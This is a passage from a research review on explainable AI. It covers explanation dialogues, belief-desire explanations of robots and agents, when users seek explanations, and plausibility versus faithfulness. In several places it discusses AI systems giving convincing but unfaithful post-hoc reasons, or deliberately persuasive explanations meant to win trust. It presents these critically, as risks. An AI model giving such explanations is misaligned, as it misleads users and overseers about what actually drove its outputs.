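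| Average result | Basic instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as co-constructive (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Messages sent by the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Participant's own rating of their understanding, before and after (1 to 5) | 2.4, 3.7 | 2.5, 3.8 |
| Correct answers on comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct answers on applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |

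The detailed instructions made people more active and made the model seem more cooperative, but did not significantly improve people's test scores. Fichtel and colleagues note that more people in this group got very high or very low comprehension scores, and suggest that the instructions helped some people. The same pattern could also mean that the instructions hurt others. The group's scores were only slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points compared with 15.6.

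The model was better at monitoring than at scaffolding. With detailed instructions, it more often asked what people already knew and checked whether they had understood. In 14 dialogues, a participant signalled that they had not understood. The model's explanations then became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto, on a standard measure of reading difficulty. These averages are only a rough guide because there were so few dialogues and the results varied so much.

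People who explained more of the topic themselves scored slightly higher on comprehension. This fits earlier evidence that explaining a topic helps people learn it, but people who already understood the topic may also have found it easier to explain.

Both groups had a conversation, so the study can't show whether talking to a model works better than reading a good text. None of the topics was a decision by an AI system, either. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3.1 and may be better at adapting to a confused listener.

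### Timing, tone and repair

Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers still treat conversation mainly as a way to deliver a finished explanation. In their view, whether an explanation works depends partly on its timing and tone, and on the system's ability to repair a misunderstanding. They support this with three scenarios based on earlier research, but present no new data.

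In one example, a health app warns Margaret, who is 72, about a pattern in her symptoms. When she asks why it warned her, it replies with a list of clinical figures, including her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads the list twice, puts the phone down and says nothing to her doctor. In another example, a student named Kimi makes the same algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time, whereas a human tutor would try something else.

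The scenarios are plausible, but they don't separate an explanation's delivery from its content. Margaret might have understood the same figures in plain words, whatever the tone. Kimi misreads which term to deal with first, and the tutor never mentions this, so she needs a different explanation more than a kinder one. The case for repair is stronger than the case for tone, because the tutor could have detected from her repeated mistakes that its explanation wasn't working.

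### Persuading without informing

A system that is good at conversation may convince people without telling them anything true. In Mathur and Desai's third scenario, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that it prioritized family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but the assistant may have come up with this reason afterwards, and he can't tell whether it influenced the recommendation.

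Grice's maxims help explain why such answers are convincing. Listeners assume that a speaker is truthful and relevant, so they take the mention of the child to mean that the child affected the choice. How far they trust the details also depends on the source. In an experiment by David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw, people remembered false assumptions in an account of a car accident as facts if it came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. People who regard software as neutral may be similarly easy to mislead.

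Fichtel and colleagues' results give the objection some support, since people rated one version of the model as more co-constructive without understanding the topic any better. This shows that people's ratings of a dialogue are a poor measure of what they learned from it, though it doesn't show that the model misled them.

Mathur and Desai acknowledge the danger, and want systems to make their uncertainty clear without disrupting the conversation. Walton's examination would help detect listeners who only think they have understood. But David could pass an examination on the assistant's answer even if it was false, so something must also ensure that the conversation reflects what the system actually did.

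Kalo, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, propose explaining AI systems using provenance, the records of the data and steps that led to a result. Their prototype explains a program that learns to define a category from examples. A language model conducts the conversation, and each prompt includes records of where the examples came from and how software extracted them. In one test, the category was Oscar-winning actors. When asked about an actor who had won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot replied that its records didn't cover this, then guessed that the category was probably limited to acting awards.

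The records gave the chatbot a basis for saying when it lacked information, but did not prevent it from guessing. Kalo and colleagues tested the prototype on six types of simulated user, with a language model as the judge. Average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and fidelity, and from 3.4 to 4.0 for transparency. Because no people took part, the test can't show whether users would notice when an answer goes beyond the records.

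## Explaining AI agents by beliefs and desires

An explanation of a classifier's output usually cites features of the input, such as a bee's stinger or an applicant's income. People explain each other's actions by beliefs, desires, intentions and traits, an everyday practice called folk psychology. If someone asks why Anna ran out of the house, a neighbour might answer that she wanted to catch the bus or thought she was late. Some AI researchers want software agents, such as Miller's rescue robot, to explain their actions in the same terms, because people already know how to follow such explanations. But people may then credit a machine with thoughts it doesn't have.

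### Reasons and other causes of behaviour

Researchers who design such explanations often rely on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who argues in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. They regard an action as intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the skill to do it and was aware of doing it. A novice who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it may meet every condition except skill, so people would hesitate to say she hit it intentionally. People often judge by quick cues, but they turn to the five conditions when they disagree.

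Malle distinguishes four kinds of explanation. The first three apply to intentional actions, and the fourth to everything else. The examples about people are his.

| Kind | What it cites | About a person | About a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | What the agent wanted or believed when deciding to act | She bought milk because she wanted to make a cake | It flew to the depot because it had to collect supplies |
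| Causal history of reasons | What led the agent to have those reasons | Anne invited Ben to dinner because she is friendly | It flew to the depot because its designers gave deliveries priority |
| Enabling factor | What made the action succeed | She hit her free throws because she had practised all week | It reached the depot because its battery was full |
| Cause | What produced an unintentional event | She was nervous because she really wanted to win | It dropped the box because a gust tipped it over |

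An explanation can cite a desire without giving a reason. For example, a player may be nervous because she wants to win, but she doesn't decide to be nervous in order to win.

Reasons describe the situation as the agent saw it, so "she thought she was late" can explain why a student rushed off even if she was early. They also have to make the action look sensible. Rushing off makes sense only if the student wanted to be on time, but the speaker can leave this out because listeners will fill it in, so reason explanations can be very short.

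A reason is also different from its causal history. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason could be "He broke the window". "She is a tyrant" could also explain her reaction, but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son".

When people rated how intentional 20 behaviours were, the ratings predicted whether they would explain each one by reasons or by mere causes, with a correlation of at least 0.90. About 80% of explanations of intentional actions cite reasons. Malle accepts that older attribution theories work fairly well for unintentional behaviour, but he thinks they fail for intentional actions because they treat every explanation as a mere cause.

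People also choose between these kinds of explanation to manage blame. A racquetball player who hits an opponent tends to say "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as an accident. A company could similarly call a harmful decision a malfunction when its system had pursued the goal its designers gave it.

### Whether people explain robots as they explain each other

In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as if they had aims and feelings. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that researchers often cite this experiment to show that people can attribute beliefs and desires to something without thinking that it has a mind.

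In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that people will expect machines to explain themselves in human terms, an argument Miller adopted. De Graaf and Malle followed it in 2019 with an experiment that analysed how people explained robots' behaviour in their own words. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite the experiment as evidence that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans.

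Thellman and de Graaf conclude that a robot should explain its intentional actions by reasons and its accidents by causes. Its software therefore has to distinguish intentional actions from accidents. The software also has to identify the particular desire behind an action, since knowing that a robot wanted something doesn't explain why it turned left. The robot has to describe objects in terms people can recognise, because its sensors work differently from human eyes and ears.

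The evidence shows how people talk about robots, but not that they understand a robot better when it explains itself by beliefs and desires. People can also make wrong assumptions about a robot. In an online experiment that Thellman and de Graaf report, 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper. While the robot was looking away, he moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. About 19% of the viewers explained the robot's next action by saying it believed the man was deceiving it. Current robots arguably cannot reason about what others are thinking, so these viewers expected too much of Pepper.

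They were also less willing than other viewers to accept an unfair offer from the robot in a bargaining task. The experiment did not assign people to hold one view of the robot or the other, so some other difference between them might account for this. Most research has looked only at simpler attributions, such as where a robot believes the ball is, as Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*

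### A robot that fetches coffee

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents suit such explanations especially well because these programs store their beliefs, desires and intentions as entries. Beliefs are facts the agent has recorded about its surroundings, desires are its goals, and intentions are plans it has adopted. The design draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan. In 2021 Michael Winikoff and three co-authors published a method that lets a BDI agent answer "why did you do that?", and in 2026 Winikoff extended it to answer "why did you do that instead of this?"

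The method uses a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal down into alternatives and steps. In the main example, the agent's goal is to get coffee, and it has three ways to do so:

- **From the kitchen.** The coffee is free but poor. The agent has to get a staff card, either its own or a colleague's, then go to the kitchen and get the coffee.
- **From Ann's office.** The coffee is free and decent, but Ann has to be in.
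- **From the shop.** The coffee is good but expensive, and the agent needs money.

To explain an action, the software collects three kinds of factor from the tree, which correspond to the kinds of reason in Malle's theory.

1. **Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree. The software leaves out a goal that only offers a choice, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee".
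2. **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the unmet conditions that ruled out alternatives.
3. **Valuings** are preferences for the chosen option over others that were also available.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. It has money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann is out. If a user asks why it got its own card, the software finds six factors, but only two remain if the user asks why it got its own card instead of a colleague's.

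| Factor | Kind | Needed when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The software removes the other four because they explain why the agent went to the kitchen at all, which it would have done with either card. It also leaves out the conditions for earlier steps, on the assumption that the user would have asked about an earlier step if it had surprised them.

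When the user doesn't name a foil, the software considers every alternative the agent could have started at the same point. It keeps any factor that belongs in the answer for at least one of them. This doesn't shorten the explanation in the coffee example, because the agent could also have set off for the shop or for Ann's office, and the four missing factors are needed to answer for those two foils.

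Stating a foil can make an explanation much shorter. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for each action and each possible foil. When the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became.

The valuings are the weakest part of these explanations. When the agent has several options, the basic method infers that it preferred the one it took. "I preferred my own card" therefore adds little to the fact that the agent chose it, and would be false if the program had picked at random. The 2021 version can add the values behind a preference, such as price or quality, but a designer has to enter them.

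### Full explanations, short ones and none

Winikoff also tested the explanations on people recruited online, who read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones and a third read none. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 because the participants failed at least one attention check, and 27 because their answers to two sets of questions about trust didn't match. This left 104, or about 35 per group.

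| Median trust, from 1 to 5 | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). Neither type changed trust significantly compared with no explanation. Elsewhere, the paper swaps the two systems' medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none.

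All participants also compared the two types directly. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no clear preference in the others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula", since the software had used tossing the pancake as the foil. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't thought of tossing it and wanted to hear that the first side was done. In the other, the drone flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The software had used charging the battery as the foil, so the contrastive explanation was only that the drone was not yet at the station, which was true but left out the low battery that most people would want to know about.

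Both failures come from the choice of foil, which participants did not make themselves. Winikoff recommends letting users state it.

An apparent mistake in the wording may also have affected the results for trust. In the last two drone scenarios, the full explanation mentions a task to guide a rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions don't include this mistake. The study also excluded people who gave inconsistent answers about trust, which is risky when trust is being measured. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, which Winikoff assumes was the case here.

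The study provides little evidence about understanding. Participants rated their own understanding, and their ratings differed between the two types of explanation in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). If there were no real differences, six independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time.

### What other methods leave users to guess

Most AI systems have no goal-plan tree. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use Malle's work to examine explanations of trained models instead. They argue that people who see an AI system as an actor will look for an account of how it represented the situation, and will make one up if the explanation doesn't include it.

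Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. The car was doing 50 km/h where the limit was 20, because debris on its camera had made it misread the sign. It then hit a bump that it couldn't detect, left the road and crashed. They sort the explanation into four parts:

- **Internal representation.** The car's software represented the sign as a 50 km/h limit, along with a rule to obey the limit.
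- **Causes of the representation.** The sign, the camera and the debris led the software to represent the limit this way.
- **External causes.** The bump helped cause the crash without affecting how the software represented anything.
- **Contrast case.** With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

Separating these parts helps anyone who wants to prevent another crash. Cleaning the camera would correct what the software represents, but repairing the road would not. Someone told only that the car was speeding might wrongly conclude that its designers had let it ignore speed limits.

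Jacovi and colleagues then checked which parts common XAI methods supply, and found that every method left something out.

| Method | What it supplies | What the user may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Parts of the input that affected the representation | In "Best Mexican I've ever had!", a highlighted "Mexican" could matter to the model as a nationality or as a type of food |
| Influential training examples | An example that affected the model's output | If a picture of a tiger led the model to label a cat a carnivore, the model could be using the stripes or something all cats share |
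| Concept attribution, which looks for human concepts in a network's internal activity | Part of the representation | The model may represent "whiskers" because of blades of grass in the background |
| Explanations generated in words | Part of the representation | "Because it has whiskers" leaves open what in the picture led to that answer |

This analysis explains more specifically why lists of feature scores can mislead people. A score for "Mexican" may be accurate, but a user who thinks the model is reacting to a nationality will predict the wrong result for a review of a fish restaurant. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that explanations supply all the parts and let users test their guesses on further cases. They judge an explanation by whether the user's mental model fits the system's later behaviour, and consider accuracy about the system helpful but not strictly necessary.

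Their evidence for the method table is a set of worked examples, and they did not test how often users make these mistakes. The analysis also assumes that users see the system as an actor, which is plausible for a car or a chatbot but less so for a program that scores loan applications. An explanation that covers every part will be longer, which could cause the same problem as the full explanations in Winikoff's study. One item for each part may be enough, but neither study tested this.

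### Whether the beliefs have to be real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended talking about machines this way. When we take what he called the intentional stance, we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. A chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still expect it to protect its queen, because it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat. On Dennett's definition, as Datteri quotes it, attributing beliefs to the program only has to help explain and predict what it does, so the player need not think it really has them.

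In Datteri's view, to attribute a belief to a robot is to think that the robot has it, so he doubts that people can do this without committing themselves to the belief's existence. People who talk this way only to predict what the robot will do, as someone might accept a premise for the sake of argument, have not really attributed anything. Others may mean something non-mental, such as a number in the robot's memory, or may be treating the robot like a character in a story. Researchers who infer what people think from their words or questionnaire answers may therefore confuse these attitudes.

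Datteri's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment on how common each attitude is. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, whom he quotes, know of no evidence that people predict a robot's behaviour differently if they think its mental states are real. But someone who takes a robot's "I want to help you" literally may trust it more than its record justifies, even if they predict its next move correctly.

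The argument for belief-desire explanations is strongest for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. When the coffee agent reports that Ann was not in her office, it refers to an entry that its program checked. A user may wrongly imagine that the agent was disappointed, but the explanation correctly identifies a cause of the action. "The record showed that Ann was out" would be just as accurate.

Neural networks generally have no explicit entries for beliefs. "The car thought the limit was 50" may still be a good summary of what happened inside one, but this has to be tested. Jacovi and colleagues describe methods that remove a concept from a network's internal activity and check whether its decision changes. If removing the representation of the speed-limit sign changed the car's speed, this would be evidence that the representation played the role of a belief. Without such a test, the sentence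 may describe only what a human driver would have been thinking. People who hear it may still assume that the belief caused the action, because *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* found that people prefer to cite beliefs that were causally relevant.

Language-model agents make this mistake easier. Such an agent might write "I want to fix the failing test, and I think the error is in the date function" before editing a file. The sentence has the form of one of Malle's reasons, but nobody programmed a corresponding desire or belief. The model learned from human writing, in which people often explain themselves this way, so it could produce the sentence whether or not it had a matching internal state. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Upol Ehsan and others in which computer science students and people without AI training both read human-like thinking into AI behaviour. The effect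 was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

The sentence is still useful if it helps a user predict what the agent will do. If the agent is treating the date function as the source of the error, it should stop editing that function once the user shows that the error is elsewhere. If it doesn't stop, it was editing the function for some other reason or for no reason.

Another approach is to infer beliefs and intentions from an agent's behaviour. Winikoff suggests applying his method to agents with other designs by first building a graph of how they behave in different situations, as Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have done for plain why-questions. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that brakes hard and stops when another vehicle tries to merge, although it could have slowed down gently or kept its speed on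 the assumption that the other driver would yield. A graph might show that the car always brakes hard when a vehicle comes within a certain distance. "It wanted to avoid a collision" would then summarise a real pattern, but an engineer could also describe that pattern without mentioning wants.

Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with people's tendency to see machines as human: design the system to fit what people expect of it, tell them what it can and can't do, or explain it as one would explain how a plane flies. An explanation can treat a system as a machine and still include its purpose. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* describes a program that schedules hospital nurses and incurs penalties for breaking rules. Giving a nurse two days off that are not consecutive adds 3 points. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 points plus one for each missing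 nurse, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. When a user asks about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and reports any bad result. A nurse can learn that she has the night shift because it would otherwise have been understaffed, which tells her the purpose of the decision without suggesting that the program believes or wants anything.

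## Why people seek explanations and when users want them

A nurse who asks why she has the night shift may want to swap it, check that the rota is fair or work out what to expect next month. Miller regards learning as the main purpose of explanation. He follows Fritz Heider, who held that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something that they can use for prediction and control. People also seek explanations to resolve a contradiction between what they believed and what they have just seen, or to decide whom to blame.

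An explainer may have a different purpose from the person seeking the explanation, such as persuasion. Miller accepts that if a system's goal is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve that goal better. A hospital that wanted fewer complaints might welcome such an explanation, but the explanation wouldn't help a nurse predict her next shift.

Explaining something also helps the explainer learn. Williams and Lombrozo found that people were more likely to discover a pattern covering many cases when prompted to explain than when given a different task. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that trying to explain something can improve understanding even if the explanation is wrong. Software that always supplies a finished explanation may deprive users of some of this benefit.

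### What makes people curious about a reason

People never ask about most of what they see. Hardly anyone wonders, for example, why a particular tree is 57 feet tall. Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) use this example in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* to introduce three studies of what makes people want an explanation, with 867 participants in total.

In the first study, 195 adults each read eight questions from Reddit, such as why ice cubes crackle when liquid is poured on them. They rated their curiosity about each answer from 1 to 7. They also rated 13 things that might affect that curiosity, including how surprising the fact was, how much they expected to learn and how useful the answer would be in future. They then chose three of the eight answers to read. An increase of one standard deviation in curiosity raised the odds of choosing an answer by 69%.

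The best predictors of curiosity were whether people expected to learn something new, whether they thought there was anything to learn, and whether they expected the answer to be useful. Ratings of how the fact fitted with what people already knew, such as surprise and novelty, accounted for 21% of the variation in curiosity, and adding expectations about the answer raised this to 51%. When predicting which answers people chose to read, the same addition raised the figure only from 5% to 9%, so their choices were much harder to predict than their curiosity ratings.

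Later studies used other questions, including some that nobody had asked, such as why dogs are a type of canine. Liquin and Lombrozo grouped the ratings into three factors and measured how much of the variation in curiosity each accounted for on its own.

| Questions about | Expected learning | Use in other cases | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts, including unasked questions | 20% | 18% | 6% |
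| Everyday facts, from Reddit only | 31% | 8% | 11% |
| Photographs new to the participants | 19% | 6% | 23% |

Surprise and novelty mattered most for the photographs. AI output is also usually new to the reader, so surprise may matter more for AI users than the everyday questions suggest.

Liquin and Lombrozo found that how easily participants could imagine a fact being otherwise was a poor predictor of their curiosity. This result does not fit well with the view that people ask why when they have an alternative in mind. Liquin and Lombrozo note, however, that they measured ease of imagining with a single question. They also suggest that an imagined alternative may affect whether someone thinks of a why-question, rather than how curious they are after reading one.

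The studies are correlational, and none of the questions concerned AI. Participants in the first study had to choose exactly three answers, so the results show which explanations people prefer but not how often they would want one if they could skip the choice.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Expecting to learn something is a good guide only if people know what they don't know. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people often don't. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

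1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

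People rated their own understanding higher before writing explanations than after. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that ordinary language encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves carry the signal. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day could mistake skill at writing prompts for knowledge of how the chatbot produces answers.

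*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* reports six preregistered experiments in which explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The usual account, that writing an explanation reveals the gaps in what someone knows about that item, doesn't explain the lower ratings for unrelated items. Trying to explain seems to make people more modest in general.

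Liquin and Lombrozo argue that people who overestimate what they know are unlikely to notice a gap or feel surprised, so they may not ask for an explanation even when one would help them. An explanation can also make people overestimate what they know, which leaves them little reason to ask anything further. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read explanations of an AI model felt they understood it but predicted its decisions on new cases poorly.

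### What users say they want and what they do

Asking users whether they want explanations is an unreliable way to find out. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out that people tend to accept a particular explanation when offered one, because accepting seems to have no downside. Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine which explanations they might have wanted.

Complaints are somewhat better evidence, because users make them without being asked about explanations. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), researchers asked people what they disliked about an AI that made moves in a problem-solving task they were working on. Five participants stressed that they needed explanations. One participant suspected the AI of choosing wrong moves on purpose.

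In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) studied people's experience of intelligent systems they already used. For the 21 people they interviewed, the effort of viewing an explanation tended to outweigh the benefit they expected from it. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. These were still stated wishes, but people recorded them during daily use, which makes them more credible than answers to a hypothetical question. The systems were everyday ones from before chatbots were common, and Bunt and colleagues describe them as low-cost, so the figure may be very different for a chatbot giving medical advice.

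More recent studies recorded what people did. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users could question a language model about an automated planner's plans. Half of the conversations ended after one question and answer, but some were much longer, and the average was 4.3 turns. Users who stopped early may have done so because the answer was good enough or because it didn't help.

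People do not always read the explanations they are given. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), people said they were interested in how a language model reached its answers, but when they were shown its reasoning as one long text, the length kept them from engaging with it.

### When people ask

Users are more likely to ask about an output they didn't expect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help and could then write it a follow-up question. They did so more often when their own answer differed from the chatbot's. Some requested explanations or sources, while others expressed doubt or asked about related matters. About 70% of the follow-ups came after responses without an explanation, so if half of all responses had one, people were more than twice as likely to ask when it was missing. But the researchers invited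 a follow-up each time, so people would probably ask less in ordinary use. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was.

People are probably also more likely to ask when they see **a chance to act on the answer**. Liquin and Lombrozo's participants were more curious about a reason if they expected it to be useful in future, but this evidence is indirect, since an answer can be useful without leading to action. People can also be wrong to expect an answer to be useful. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, imagine someone who keeps asking why a forecasting agent predicts a bad outcome, hoping to reverse it, although the outcome depends on things nobody involved can control.

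The effort of reading an explanation also matters, as Bunt and colleagues' interviews suggest. Designers can reduce this effort without removing the explanation. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Unstructured explanations added more than twice as much time to people's choices as structured ones did.

The evidence that **high stakes** make people ask is weaker, because none of these studies varied the stakes while keeping the question the same. High stakes may even discourage people from asking. Beretta and Rinzivillo use Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people decide whether to seek information by considering how it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. Someone planning their finances with an AI assistant may skip the section on the assistant's limitations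 because reading it would make them anxious. Beretta and Rinzivillo present no data, but their example is a good reason not to assume that people will ask most when the stakes are highest.

### Explanations during an automated drive

A passenger in a self-driving car may have only seconds to ask about something before it has passed. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a voice that spoke immediately at every event with one that could also wait 20 seconds or stay silent. In virtual reality, 41 people rode as passengers with both voices and rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first rating in each pair is for the voice that always spoke immediately.

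| Event | Passenger's activity | What the selective voice did | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Stayed silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
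| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Stayed silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Delaying the messages made them less disruptive and did not significantly change how useful people found them. Giving no message was also less disruptive, but people valued the messages even when they could see the pedestrian themselves. Some wanted to hear that the car had noticed, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." A message can therefore be worth giving even if passengers learn nothing new about the road from it.

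People who trusted automated vehicles less at the start also favoured the selective voice less, with a correlation of 0.79 between initial trust and how much more appropriate they found that voice. This suggests that no single policy will suit every passenger.

Passengers could not ask the car anything, so the experiment measured ratings rather than requests. The voice announced events and did not answer why-questions. The researchers had decided in advance when the selective voice would speak, so the results don't show that software could make these choices well. All participants were between 19 and 30.

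### On demand or by default

These findings support giving explanations only on request. If people want an explanation 7% of the time, a system that always gives one wastes their attention the other 93%. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe an agent that explains every step of a complex task so thoroughly that its user can't finish the task. By asking, users also specify what they want to know, so the system doesn't have to infer it.

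The people who most need an explanation may not ask for one. Users in the chatbot study asked more often when they disagreed with the answer, and someone who accepts a wrong answer because it sounds right lacks that reason to ask. Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people who generally trust a system see little point in checking it, and that people who have used one for weeks may assume they already know how it works.

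*Show Me How* (2025) gave people counterfactual explanations and a chatbot to discuss them with. Users who were already informed asked more follow-up questions than novices, and about 65% of them consulted the visual explanations, compared with about 29% of novices. The study had only 34 participants. If the two groups were equal in size, these figures correspond to 11 and 5 people, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

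In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw only the answer. Those who had no idea how to solve it did much better with an explanation. If novices ask for explanations less often than people with more knowledge, a system that explains only when asked will mostly help people who could have managed without an explanation.

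Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, noted that earlier studies relied on users explicitly requesting explanations, and looked for triggers that an agent could use to decide for itself when to explain. Instead of explaining everything by default, a system could offer unprompted explanations only when its output is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. But people may dislike explanations that appear only some of the time. In *Less or More*, people were less satisfied with adaptive explanations than with short, structured ones that were always shown. They also accepted about 6 percentage points more recommendations with the structured explanations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

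Giving a short explanation by default, and more detail on request, would address much of the objection with few drawbacks. For important decisions, a system could also borrow Rozenblit and Keil's method and ask users to explain how they think it reached its answer before it tells them. This might show them that they have something to ask. It would take effort, so it would suit a doctor reviewing an unusual diagnosis better than someone choosing a film.

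### End users, people affected by decisions, and developers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns end users, who see many outputs and can often ignore an explanation they don't need. A short explanation by default suits them, as long as they can easily ask for more.

A person affected by a decision is in a different position. A loan applicant may get only one decision a year, and it may matter a great deal to her. Reading a page about it takes little effort by comparison, and she can use the answer to correct an error or apply again. But she often deals with a letter or a bank employee rather than the system, and she may not know that a model was involved. She won't ask for an explanation if she doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so the bank should include one with the decision. *Show Me How* comes closest to testing this situation because its tasks were about how to obtain a better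 outcome, but the researchers set those tasks.

Bhatt and colleagues found that developers were the main users of explanation methods in practice, and developers can run these methods whenever they like. Surprise is a poor guide to when they should do so, because a model can give the expected answer for a bad reason. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have looked fine to any engineer who asked for explanations only when it made a mistake. To find such faults, developers also need to examine explanations of correct, unsurprising outputs, even though these are the explanations end users have least reason to read.

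## Human-like explanations and faithfulness to the model

An engineer who checks her model's correct outputs for hidden faults needs an accurate account of what the model did. But according to research on how people explain things, a good explanation is short, leaves out most of the causes and suits the listener. Each of these qualities can make an explanation less faithful to the model.

People make the same adjustments when they explain things to each other. But someone who cites lightning to explain a forest fire has normally chosen it from causes they believe contributed to the fire. Software can generate an explanation that reads just as well but cites something that had no effect on the output.

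### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Researchers often confuse the two. For example, some systems include a second program that learned to write explanations from human-written examples. Its explanations may be very plausible, but nothing ties them to the model's calculations.

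Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. An implausible one would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

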